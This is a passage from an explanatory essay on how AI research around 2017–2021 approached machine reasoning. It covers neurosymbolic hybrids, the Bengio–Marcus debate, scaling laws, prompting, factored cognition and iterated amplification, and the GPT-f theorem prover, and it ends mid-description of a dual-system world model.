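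Marcus gives an example of how the parts would work together. At noon, a child is alone in a room with a closed jar that contains a cookie. At 12:05 the jar is still closed but the cookie is gone. The cognitive model contains both scenes. The system combines them with the general knowledge that a cookie can't leave a closed jar, and with knowledge about children that suggests a motive. Without earlier experience of missing cookies, it can then infer that the child opened the jar, took the cookie, ate it and closed the jar. It can also infer that the child took the cookie before eating it, but may have closed the jar before or after eating.

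Marcus and two colleagues had already written some general knowledge about containers as logical axioms, such as that two separate objects cannot overlap in space. They hoped that a robot could use the axioms to work out where water would come out of an unfamiliar kind of kettle. Marcus knew of no system that could learn axioms like these. He also thought that hybrids were necessary for robust AI but not sufficient, so a failed hybrid would not disprove his view.

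Working hybrids already existed. AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI company DeepMind that beat the best human Go players, used neural networks to judge positions and a conventional tree search to explore possible moves. According to Marcus, the networks alone played worse. AlphaGo is a good example of the division of labour he had in mind, since the networks supplied something like a player's intuition and the search something like calculation. But Go has a small set of exact rules that programmers can write down, and nobody has a similar list for everyday situations such as those involving children and cookies.

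### What did Bengio and Marcus disagree about?

Marcus and Bengio debated on 23 December 2019 at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio directed. In Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020), Marcus described the question as whether big data and deep learning alone were enough for artificial general intelligence. Bengio thought the networks of 2019 were not enough, but he counted his proposed extensions as deep learning too, so his answer depends on what the term covers.

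Much of the argument was about words. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, reported that the two found common ground on building hybrid systems but differed over terminology and the history of the methods. The debate page, *The Best Way Forward For AI*, lists five replies they exchanged over the following days. One of Bengio's gave his definition of deep learning, and one of Marcus's had "terminology" in its title. In MIT Technology Review's *Gary Marcus and Danny Lange*, Marcus recalled Bengio saying in the debate that deep learning's only commitment was to be neurologically based. Under a definition that broad, a network that manipulated symbols would still count as deep learning.

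Marcus and Bengio also described the same technique differently. Marcus welcomed Bengio's plan to pass variables by name as a standard tool of symbol manipulation, while Bengio saw it as a way to do without symbolic AI. This may be why accounts of the debate differ. Marcus later wrote in a Noema essay that Bengio had "explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation". That seems to conflict with Smith's report of common ground, unless the two men meant different things by a hybrid.

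Marcus proposed settling such cases by checking whether the parts of a working network correspond to variables, bindings and operations. If they do, both neural networks and symbol manipulation have won, and if none do, symbol manipulation has lost. This test is fair in principle, but no neural network's success could count against his position until someone had worked out how the network achieved it. In 2020 that was rarely possible, even for networks much smaller than GPT-3.

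Some of the disagreement was real, though. After the debate Bengio bet that variants of deep learning could achieve "symbolic-like computation", the kind people perform. He expected these systems to have human limitations, such as handling only a few levels of recursion. A program with the two ancestor rules handles fifty generations as easily as three, but a person loses track, and Bengio's network probably would too. Marcus, who wanted machines that people could rely on, would see that as a defect. Bengio accepted it in exchange for a system that could learn, handle uncertainty and avoid the enormous searches of symbolic AI.

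They also differed on how much structure to build in. Bengio was happy to specify convolution in advance because it took only "three lines of code", but was wary of going much further. Marcus replied that over 90% of human genes are active in the development of the brain, so evolution could have specified detailed structure. That shows that innate knowledge is possible, but not that people have a built-in framework for causality or that a machine needs one. Marcus had a better answer to the argument that the brain is all neural networks. He pointed out that nobody thinks computers should do without floating-point chips just because brains don't have them.

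Other leaders of deep learning were less accommodating than Bengio. Marcus wrote in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* that LeCun had called his defence of hybrids "mostly wrong", and that Hinton had compared working on symbols to working on gasoline engines when electric ones were obviously better.

D'Avila Garcez and Lamb thought researchers should ask how a machine should compute with symbols, inside or outside a network, and how efficiently, rather than debate "symbols versus neurons". Some operations are easy inside a network and very hard outside it, or the reverse. A short conventional algorithm can exactly perform unification, the step in which a logic program finds values that make two expressions match, but getting a neural network to do it is notoriously difficult. So even a researcher who hopes that networks will eventually reason by themselves might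 use a conventional program for unification in the meantime.

### Choosing between a fast and a slow solver

A machine with both kinds of component has to decide when to use each. Booch and colleagues made this one of ten research questions in their October 2020 paper, which loosely matched System 1 with machine learning and System 2 with logic, search and planning. The other questions were very broad, such as how to measure the quality of a combined system, how it should handle moral dilemmas, and whether it is a flaw or an advantage that human System 2 does one thing at a time. The paper didn't answer the questions, but it suggested that a system might switch to slow reasoning when the fast component finds no solution, when a mistake would have serious consequences, or when the system will have to explain its decision.

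Largely the same group proposed a design a year later. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI: the Role of Metacognition*, called it SOFAI, for "slow and fast AI". Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking, and here it refers to a controller that chooses between two kinds of solver. Fast solvers rely on past experience and take the same time however large the problem is, like GPT-3 producing a token. Slow solvers reason about the problem and usually need more time and memory. The controller also has access to records of how well each solver has done before and what it cost to run. It works as follows:

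1. When a problem arrives, a fast solver immediately proposes an answer and reports how confident it is.
2. The controller checks whether there is enough time and memory to consider the matter further. If not, it accepts the fast answer.
3. It compares the solver's confidence with the reward it expects for the task. If the confidence is high enough, it accepts the fast answer.
4. Otherwise it uses its records to estimate what the slow solver would achieve and what running it would cost.
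5. It runs the slow solver only if the expected improvement is greater than the cost.

In the last step, the researchers were multiplying the expected reward of the fast answer by the solver's confidence. The slow solver therefore runs if

R₂ − c × R₁ > K

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards expected from the fast and slow solvers, c is the fast solver's confidence, and K is the cost of running the slow one. Suppose a robot's fast solver proposes a move worth 10 points and is 60% confident, so the move counts as 6. If the slow solver usually earns 9, the expected improvement is 3. The robot should stop to think if that costs 2 points but not if it costs 4.

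This gives a machine a way to spend more effort on problems that seem to need it, which GPT-3 lacked. But it depends heavily on the fast solver's confidence. If the fast solver has high confidence in a wrong answer, the controller accepts that answer in step 3 and never runs the slow solver. People make the same mistake. Most of those who got Kahneman and Amos Tversky's Linda problem wrong probably saw no reason to think again.

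More seriously, the design assumed enough past experience of exactly the same problem to estimate the rewards. Deliberation is most useful on new problems, which have no such records. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet dealt with similarity between problems. They were building two versions, one to find paths through a grid and another to make plans that account for what other agents know, but they reported no results.

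### Searching for programs

Between 2017 and 2019, François Chollet, the Google engineer who created the deep learning library Keras, proposed that a machine should solve a new problem by searching for a program that solves it. A trained network would supply the intuition about which programs to try. Marcus mostly wanted machines to reason with stored knowledge, whereas Chollet wanted them to write the rules themselves.

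Researchers call this program synthesis. The machine gets a few examples of inputs and outputs and searches for a program that fits them all. Given Marcus's four binary numbers, it might find both "copy the input" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0". If it is designed to favor shorter programs, it will choose the first and copy 1111 correctly. Marcus cited Flash Fill, a Microsoft Excel feature that works out a rule from examples in a spreadsheet, as a symbolic system that often did better than neural networks on such tasks.

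Searching for a program is difficult because there are so many possible ones. With 30 operations to choose from at each step, there are about 24 million five-step programs (30⁵) and about 656 billion eight-step programs (30⁸). *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of the field, describes the usual first remedy, which is to search in a small language designed for one type of problem. A language for editing text, for instance, needs commands for finding and replacing words but not for drawing circles.

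The second remedy is the learned intuition. If a network could narrow the 30 operations to the three most promising at each step, only 3⁸, or 6,561, eight-step programs would remain. The network doesn't have to pick the best of the three, because the machine can run each program on the examples and check the results, but the three must include the correct operation. If they include it 95% of the time at each step, all eight correct operations will be among the suggestions in only about 66% of cases (0.95⁸), so a sensible system would widen the search after a failure.

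*Write, Execute, Assess* (2019) combined neural networks with program execution. One network proposed the next piece of code, the computer ran the unfinished program, and a second network judged from the result whether the program was on the right track. The system worked on many programs at once and favoured the most promising. Running the code helps because a tiny change in a program's text can completely change what it does, so the text is a poor guide to progress. On programs for editing text and drawing two- and three-dimensional shapes, the method beat the alternatives the researchers tried.

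This is closer to deliberation than Bengio's experiments with RIMs. The machine tries something, uses the result to choose what to do next, and can spend longer on harder problems. But the tasks were narrow and had examples the machine could check its answers against. Many questions that people think hard about, such as whether to take a job, have no such test.

Chollet cared about the efficiency of the search as well as its success. He defined intelligence as the efficient acquisition of new skills, as *MADIL* (2025) reports, so a machine that found the right program only after trying billions of others would show little intelligence. His ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, were meant to measure this. But he later noted, as quoted in *Hey Pentti, We Did It Again!* (2025), that "extremely crude" search could match people on ARC if it had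 the right language. In that case, much of the intelligence would come from whoever designed the language. *LILO* (2023) calls this design work a "painstaking process", since the designer has to anticipate which patterns will be common in the tasks.

### Who supplies the symbols?

Doug Lenat started CYC, a symbolic AI project, in 1984 to give a computer common sense. People spent thousands of person-years writing facts about psychology, politics, biology and other subjects in precise logic. At its best, CYC could infer from the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* what each character believed and intended at a particular moment, which Marcus considered far beyond anything in deep learning at the time. But experts had first translated the story into logic by hand, because CYC had little ability to read. It also couldn't see, and Marcus suspected that it was brittle because its conclusions depended on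 exactly how people had described a situation. He acknowledged that most researchers who knew of CYC regarded it as a failure.

CYC illustrates the main objection to adding symbols, which Bengio had also raised. People have to write the rules by hand, and the symbols are not grounded in perception. The resulting system also works only in situations that its writers anticipated.

Supporters of hybrids replied that the neural network would supply what CYC had lacked. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb gave the example of adding two handwritten digits. A network learns to recognise the digits, which connects the symbol 7 to handwritten sevens, and a conventional program adds them. If the network reads 99% of digits correctly, it will read two five-digit numbers without error about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), and the program will then always add them correctly. GPT-3, which didn't have to read handwriting,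 got at most 9% of sums of that length right. With longer numbers, the network would be more likely to misread a digit, but the program would add just as reliably.

This works well for digits because people have already decided what the symbols are. In most situations, a machine would have to find useful symbols itself. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb proposed extracting rules from trained networks. If a network has learned that features of type A always appear with features of type B, a program can write this as a rule about all A and B, reason with it, and use the conclusions to guide further training. They admitted that a finite number of examples can never prove that a rule always holds, so the machine would have to accept rules without proof and revise them later. They also reported that errors could accumulate when researchers extracted rules from a network layer by layer.

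So hybrids had a convincing answer to the grounding objection where the symbols were obvious, but elsewhere they had only a research programme. Marcus said much the same about his fourth step, getting from a text or a video to a cognitive model, which he considered a very hard problem that nobody had automated. A program that could turn an ordinary plot summary into the kind of logic CYC used would have been a major advance. Marcus thought that language models, though they had learned from so much text, were too unreliable, at least in their current form, to supply a reasoning system with its facts.

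## The case that larger models and better prompts would be enough

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought that a language model would understand what it was writing about if it predicted text well enough, without a separate part for reasoning. In a lecture in March 2019 he said that perfectly predicting the next word "would be the equivalent of understanding". When Seabrook (2019) asked him about the remark for *The Next Word*, an article in The New Yorker, Sutskever said he had used "understanding" informally. He meant that a system that predicted the next word well enough ought to understand, and that one that predicted less well would understand incompletely. He added that researchers couldn't rule out understanding in a network as big as the brain, which has trillions of connections, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-2 had parameters. Seabrook estimated that networks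 could match the brain's raw processing capacity by about 2024, but he was not estimating when they would reason.

### Why prediction might require reasoning

Most words are fairly easy to predict from the words just before them, but some are not. After "27 × 14 =", a model that has never seen this product can reliably predict 378 only by calculating it. In the last chapter of a detective story, the word after "the murderer was" depends on clues scattered over the whole book, an example Sutskever used in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). Training favours whatever improves the predictions, so it should also favour any process in the network that does the arithmetic or identifies the murderer.

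In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written after GPT-3 came out in 2020, the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern explained why he thought a network could not keep relying on memorised answers. A network learns a short list of sums more easily than a general method of addition, so it memorises at first. But there are 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers and about 8 billion ways to add two five-digit ones. With enough varied text, the list becomes too long to memorise, and the simplest way to predict the sums is to add. Gwern expected the same to happen with logic, causality and people's motives, because human writing depends on all of them.

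He also sketched the order in which a model would learn, tracking its progress in bits per character, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Random guessing scores 8 bits.

| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
| 3–4 | Which words exist, and some punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
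| 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1–2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| 0.7 | As much as people know |

These figures are rough, but they show why Gwern thought "the last bits are deepest". A model that always chose correctly between "he" and "she" would save less than 0.02 bits per character compared with one that guessed. The remaining errors are even rarer, such as ice cream that melts in a freezer, or a character who is alive and then dead ten sentences later. Avoiding them takes something like common sense or reasoning, but improves the average very little.

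This is a good argument that a perfect predictor would have to reason, but a weaker one that training will produce such a predictor. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes has to factor the product, which for large enough primes takes far more computation than a few runs through any network. So no real model can predict everything, and the claim has to be about predicting well enough. Ordinary arithmetic poses a similar problem. People often do the working on scrap paper and publish only the answer, so the model has to do in a single run what took the writer several steps.

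Gwern wrote that before GPT-3, the argument had felt "too much like a magic trick". He worried that learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or that a model might keep absorbing facts forever without learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him that the approach would probably work.

### The scaling law

The best evidence that larger models would keep improving came from OpenAI in January 2020, four months before GPT-3. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers of different sizes and measured their loss. For each token in a text, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave it 10% has a loss of 2.30 on that token, and one that gave it 90% has a loss of 0.11. Averaged over a large amount of text, and with plenty of training data,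 the loss followed a simple formula:

L(N) = (N꜀ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions, and N꜀ is a constant of about 88 trillion. Multiplying N by ten reduces the loss by 16% (10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84), and doubling N reduces it by 5%. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size and 1.60 for one of GPT-3's size. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens therefore rises from about 10% to about 20%.

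The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, so GPT-3 tested the trend at more than a hundred times that size. Gwern had expected the improvement to slow before 100 billion parameters, but it didn't. Neither Bengio nor Marcus could offer a successful forecast over that range for their own proposals.

Some of the other results addressed Bengio's complaints about deep learning. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same loss. They also improved on kinds of text they had not trained on, such as books and Wikipedia. Their loss on this text was higher than on the kind they had trained on by a roughly constant amount, so the two fell together. This is a modest form of generalisation, since books differ from web pages much less than a foreign town differs from the places a driver knows.

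The design of the network mattered little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This seems to support the view that no special architecture was missing. But layers are also the steps a network goes through before it produces a token, so cutting them from 48 to 6 should hurt a model whose predictions depend on long chains of reasoning. Either the models did little such reasoning, or it had little effect on their average loss.

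The law also implies steeply diminishing returns, since halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. It cannot hold forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning theory text, adds a minimum loss to the formula and treats such laws as describing only the range researchers have measured. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their own formulas would contradict one another at about a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day). They thought this point was many orders of magnitude away, but their estimate of its location could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, more than a third of the computing at the estimated point.

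### When would reasoning appear?

The scaling law predicts an average over all tokens, and the tokens that require reasoning may be a tiny fraction of them. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a new model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.0002, which is about a hundredth of one percent of GPT-3's loss. A model could also reduce its loss by 16% by becoming much better at predicting names and clichés, without learning any arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues recognised this problem and compared the loss to the size of an economy, which grows smoothly but can't be used to predict which technologies people will invent.

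Test scores can also jump when the underlying skill improves gradually. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 60% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right 8% of the time. At 95% per digit, it succeeds 77% of the time. Someone who looked only at whole answers might conclude that the model had suddenly learned to add.

Gwern tried to extrapolate anyway. He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and projected 1.24 for a hypothetical GPT-4 with a thousand times as much computing as GPT-3. But the first figure is in different units from the other two. In the scaling law's units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 had reduced it by a quarter, not by half as he thought. The correction helps his case a little, because the projected 28% reduction from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then be slightly larger than the reduction from GPT-2 to GPT-3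 that had impressed him so much.

Gwern did not know what a model would gain from that reduction, and he knew of nobody who did. He guessed from the graphs that models would solve many benchmarks, such as WinoGrande, a test of common sense, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. He thought companies could already afford models with trillions of parameters, at perhaps $10 million to $100 million each. He gave no probability that such models would reason. Later forecasters avoided part of the difficulty of predicting what models would gain by extrapolating scores on mathematics tests directly.

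Another pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, wrote the most careful objection, in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*. Even if a perfect predictor would be generally intelligent, we wouldn't know how close to perfect a model has to get. The abilities people care about might need ten times more scale, or they might depend on a final reduction in loss too small to measure. Enthusiasts expected the next increase in size to bring more intelligence mainly because the last one had. That is some evidence, but it comes from a single increase, and the scaling law adds less to it than the smooth curves suggest.

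### Better prompts

The case also depended on prompts. Gwern spent much of the summer of 2020 experimenting with GPT-3 and concluded that many of its reported failures were the fault of the people testing it. He argued that a good sample proves a model has an ability, while a bad one shows only that a particular prompt didn't bring it out. He compared this to giving an IQ test to a child, who can easily fail because they dislike the examiner but can hardly get a top score by accident.

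GPT-3's arithmetic, for example, improved enormously when he put commas in long numbers, which changed how the model's vocabulary divided them into tokens. Results also depend on how the tester chooses each output token. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that GPT-3 gives the same answer every time if the tester always takes the most likely next token. That answer can be wrong even when generating several answers and ranking them would almost always find the right one. So OpenAI's published scores were lower limits on what GPT-3 could do.

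The argument gives better support for the claim that a model can sometimes do a task than for the claim that it will do it when someone needs it to. Good samples can also come from luck or memory, particularly when the person choosing them has seen many others. Gwern estimated that he read 50 to 100 of GPT-2's poems to find one worth showing, and only three to five of GPT-3's, which is a big improvement, but he was still selecting them. For a sum, a tester who changes the prompt until the answer is right has to know the answer already. If no failure counts against an ability, the claim that the model has it can't be refuted. A fairer test would fix the prompt in advance and then try it on new questions.

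GPT-3 tended to answer nonsense questions as if they made sense, but one user found a prompt that got it to reply "yo be real" instead. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and a frequent co-author of Marcus, tested an extended version of that prompt. He added three examples, gave GPT-3 the option of saying "I don't know", and reported every question he asked. The new prompt got GPT-3 to reject questions, but it didn't reliably reject the right ones. It sometimes replied "yo be real" to meaningful questions, and it said it didn't know the answers to many easy ones.

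### How much thought does fluent writing need?

Some of the people most impressed by GPT-2 were more interested in what its writing implied about humans than in what larger models would do. Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and blogger, argued in 2019 that people who are not concentrating also produce and accept fluent text without much thought. OpenAI's samples looked normal to her when she skimmed them, but when she read carefully she found unicorns with one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and a morning mist that cleared as day turned to dusk. Some of her acquaintances could find nothing wrong even when she asked them to look. She had also interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright in conversation, though most could not solve a simple maths problem.

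Constantin's evidence was anecdotal, but Seabrook got a similar result. He had GPT-2 continue a passage by the psychologist Steven Pinker and asked people to mark where Pinker stopped. Almost everyone failed, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's research director. The only one who succeeded was David Ferrucci, who had led development of IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and was betting on hybrid systems.

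Constantin thought machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but that explicit reasoning was generally beyond it at the time, which is close to Bengio's diagnosis. She did not expect reasoning to come automatically with larger models. Her essay makes GPT-2 look more human, but it also weakens the evidence from good samples, since readers who skim will credit a model with thought that isn't there.

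Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, drew a more optimistic conclusion that month. A researcher had told him that GPT-2 was only a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended up the internet. Alexander replied that the same was true of people, in an essay that the SSC Podcast (2019) read aloud. He imagined a series of plagiarists, each changing more of the original than the last, which suggests that copying and understanding differ only in degree. In Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* he argued that prediction is a very general method that the brain uses for much more than language, though he thought it an exaggeration to say the brain does nothing else. He called GPT-2 a step toward general intelligence. If he was right, reasoning might turn out to be more of the same process. But his examples, such as finishing "I'm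 going to the restaurant to get a bite to ___", involve words that come to mind before any conscious thought, so they are evidence about System 1.

In their own 2019 essay, which was about language rather than reasoning, Nostalgebraist argued that linguists should take GPT-2 seriously, because they had long debated what a machine would need to produce human-like sentences and now had one to examine. Nostalgebraist accepted Marcus's old proof that simple networks can't extend a rule to digits that never varied in their training data. But they argued that newer networks succeeded because they had more structure, much as Marcus had wanted, and that the transformer was specially suited to language.

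About a year later nostalgebraist retracted much of this. OpenAI's scaling research had made it more plausible that older kinds of network would do as well as transformers if given enough data and computing power. It had also shown that transformers worked for images, video and mathematics. The essay had also overstated the resemblance to Marcus's ideas, since Marcus wanted designers to build in much more knowledge than a transformer contains. Nostalgebraist still considered GPT-2 valuable evidence about language. The retraction brought nostalgebraist closer to the scaling camp on architecture, but nostalgebraist still doubted that feasible increases in size would bring much more intelligence.

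### Marcus's reply

Marcus answered Sutskever in January 2020, in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. He called prediction "a component of comprehension, not the whole thing". He argued that Shakespeare's audience may not have expected him to compare someone to a summer's day, but they understood the comparison. Marcus thought comprehension was mainly working out what had happened. When he gave GPT-2 a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, it completed the sentence with a total of five. It gave a total of 24 cookies for four plates with one cookie each. GPT-2 got about 21% right on a pilot benchmark of such questions.

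Sutskever claimed that a system couldn't predict well enough without understanding. The Shakespeare example doesn't contradict this, because it shows only that a person can understand a word without having predicted it. Even a perfect predictor would miss some of Shakespeare's choices, because it would give only the probability of each word. The trophy example arguably supports Sutskever's claim, since a model that reliably predicted the total, whatever the objects and numbers, would have to keep count somehow.

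Marcus's reply is much stronger against the assumption that training would be enough. GPT-2 had learned that a number comes next, but not which number. Marcus took this as a sign that researchers should invest in other approaches, while Sutskever could take it as a sign that GPT-2 was too small. Marcus's tests covered only one size of model, so they could not show which interpretation was right. Sutskever later became more cautious about next-token prediction, though not about its potential. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it might surpass human performance and would go "really, really far", but that it probably wouldn't be the final form of general AI. He expected that final form to combine it with older ideas.

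## The case that slow reasoning can be assembled from fast judgements

Some researchers agreed that neural networks made good quick judgements and poor slow ones. They proposed calling a fast network many times on small questions and combining its answers, rather than trying to make the network itself reason. Whether this can work depends on how far slow thinking can be broken into quick judgements, as Ng had suggested the security guard's job can.

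### Fifteen minutes at a time

*Factored Cognition*, from the non-profit research group Ought, poses the question as a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also gets 15 minutes, but runs so fast that its answer arrives immediately. If every copy can delegate to 100 more, the third level of delegation has a million copies. Ought used the term "factored cognition" for breaking thought into small, mostly independent tasks in this way, and wanted to know which problems the method could not solve.

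In a talk in May 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought described how real people could stand in for the copies. Each participant gets a workspace with one question. They can answer it, make notes on a scratchpad, or ask sub-questions, which go to other participants. Nobody sees the whole tree of questions, so what one participant works out reaches the others only if someone writes it down. A whole novel wouldn't fit into a workspace, so participants pass each other references to long texts instead of the texts themselves.

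Such a tree can in principle carry out any computation, because people can follow a program one instruction at a time. It fails at a problem only if nobody can find the right program in short, separate sittings. Multiplication and rough numerical estimates are easy to split up. Stuhlmüller expected more trouble with an exercise from the middle of a maths textbook. A student who gets that far has learned concepts by solving many easier exercises, whereas a participant who has never seen the book has only 15 minutes to work on the exercise.

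Fifteen minutes is much longer than a System 1 judgement takes, so participants would still be deliberating. Ought planned to record what they did in their workspaces and train a network to do the same. In January 2020 it reported an experiment, without machine learning, on arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, but not the review or the other steps. They could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones because they noticed implausible steps in the arguments for false claims. This is modest support for the idea that slow reasoning can be assembled from smaller judgements, since judging an argument that someone has already divided into steps is probably easier than dividing up a new problem.

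### Iterated amplification

A tree of a million people is far too slow and expensive to use. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI researcher who sat on Ought's board, proposed training a network to reproduce the answers of a small tree, then building the next tree from copies of that network. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei called this iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). They intended it for tasks that nobody can do or even judge well alone, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Copies of the network could estimate the building costs, likely delays and effects on different passengers, and a person would weigh their answers.

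The training is a loop:

1. A person receives a question and splits it into sub-questions.
2. Copies of the current network answer the sub-questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The network trains on the original question and the combined answer, so it learns to give that answer directly.
5. The loop starts again with the improved network, which can handle harder sub-questions.

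At first the network answers at random, so the person can answer only questions they can manage without its help. Once the network has learned those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the network then learns too. A second network learns to imitate the person, so the person doesn't have to split up every question.

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles with exact answers. One of them is equivalent to a row of 64 boxes, each containing a slip with the number of a box. The task might be to find where someone ends up after starting at box 5 and following the slips 13 times. The splitter breaks this into two questions about 6 moves, the second starting from the box where the first ends, and then looks up one more slip. Each question about 6 moves splits into two questions about 3.

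In these experiments a short program, rather than a person, split the questions. The network learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

The result shows that the loop can work, but the program always had a way to split the question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split real problems. They thought it likely, partly because the splitting doesn't have to be efficient. The network has something to learn from if ten copies together do even slightly better than one, but it stops improving if this doesn't remain true in every round.

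The finished network answers directly without splitting anything, perhaps by a very different method from the one that produced its training data. In Kahneman's terms, the loop turns System 2 work into a learned skill, which belongs to System 1. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) had already described a program for the board game Hex in this way. A tree search, the program's System 2, found better moves than the network did. The network learned to suggest such moves immediately, and its suggestions improved the next search. The rules of Hex determine who has won, but Christiano and colleagues had no such external measure and relied on the splitter's way of combining answers.

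A network can compress only so much slow work into a fast answer. Stuhlmüller expected repeated rounds to use up the capacity of the network being trained. After that, harder questions would have to be split into parts when they were asked.

### Predicting slow judgements from fast ones

In the fourth step of the loop, a network must predict what a slower process would conclude. According to Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, this is at first much like predicting what a person would conclude after careful thought. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict such conclusions for questions that call for arithmetic or research. Owain Evans, then at the University of Oxford, worked on the project jointly with Ought.

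The researchers quoted Ng's one-second rule and wanted machine learning to handle judgements that take longer. Such judgements are hard to collect, since carefully checking one video lecture might take five hours. They hoped to train mostly on quick guesses, with a few slow judgements added.

More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgements. In one task, they estimated the probability of statements such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg". They answered within 15 seconds, could change their answer during the next minute, and then had three more minutes. In the other task, they had eight minutes in total to judge claims by American politicians and could search the web.

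The algorithms then had to predict each person's final probability. The table gives their average squared error, where lower is better.

| Method | Numerical estimates | Politicians' claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm, with all slow judgements in the training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best algorithm, with about 97% of them removed | 0.112 | 0.127 |

The algorithms' scores fell fairly little when most of the slow judgements were missing, as the researchers had hoped. But even with the full data, the scores were not much above 50%, particularly on politics. The algorithm that scored best on the full data ignored the question's wording and relied on other people's answers to the same question, so it would have been useless on a new one.

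Evans and colleagues blamed their data. The volunteers' slow answers were only a little better than their fast ones, and each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for an algorithm to learn which were difficult. The language models they tried mostly memorised the small dataset. In a set of slides, they described the project as a way to "spend a million dollars cleverly and get no conference paper out of it". Because of these data problems, the experiment, which came seven months before GPT-2, provides little evidence about what a larger language model could have done.

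### Proof steps and a strict checker

Slow reasoning is much easier to build from fast suggestions in mathematics, because a computer can check each step. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) trained a language model to propose steps in formal proofs and called the system GPT-f. They used Metamath, a proof system with a library of about 38,000 proofs. Its checker accepts a step only if it correctly applies an axiom or an earlier theorem.

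Suppose the goal is to prove that 3 + 2 = 5. The model can propose the rule that if A = B and B = C, then A = C, with 3 + 2 as A and 5 as C. It also has to supply B, which does not appear in the goal and could hardly be found by mechanical search. The model might generate 4 + 1. That leaves two smaller goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second is Metamath's definition of 5, so only the first still needs a proof.

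For each goal, the model proposed 32 steps. The checker discarded the invalid ones, and the search moved on to the goals that looked most promising. In the final test, GPT-f could work on 256 goals in each of 32 attempts per theorem, which allows more than 260,000 proposals. It proved 56.22% of about 1,000 theorems that Polu and Sutskever had kept out of the training data, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system. GPT-f also found 23 proofs shorter than the existing ones, which the Metamath library adopted.

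Much of this success came from repeated attempts. On another set of theorems, GPT-f proved 42.9% with two attempts each and 56.5% with 32. It also improved when it learned from earlier searches to predict which goals it would prove. Increasing the model's size helped less consistently. With the same pretraining, a model with 700 million parameters proved 42.6% of the theorems and one with 1.5 billion proved 42.4%, perhaps because there were too few proofs to train the larger model properly.

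GPT-f is probably the best evidence from the period that fast suggestions can add up to reasoning, since finding a proof is clearly hard. It is also a hybrid in Marcus's sense, because the network generated the suggestions and a conventional program of a few hundred lines guaranteed that the proofs were valid.

### GPT-3 with a small world model

Maxwell Nye, a student at MIT, led a study of whether a checker could also help with ordinary language. *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Nye, Tessler and colleagues, 2021) begins with a puzzle that psychologists use to separate the two systems. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. GPT-3 answered 10 cents, and when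 the researchers changed the total to $1.30, it answered 30 cents.

Their remedy left GPT-3 as it was and added a small program, which they called a world model. The program records where each person is, where each object is and who is holding it. It also contains a few rules, for instance that nobody can pick up an object in another room. If Daniel has picked up an apple and GPT-3 proposes "Mary dropped the apple there" as the next sentence of the story, the system goes through three steps:

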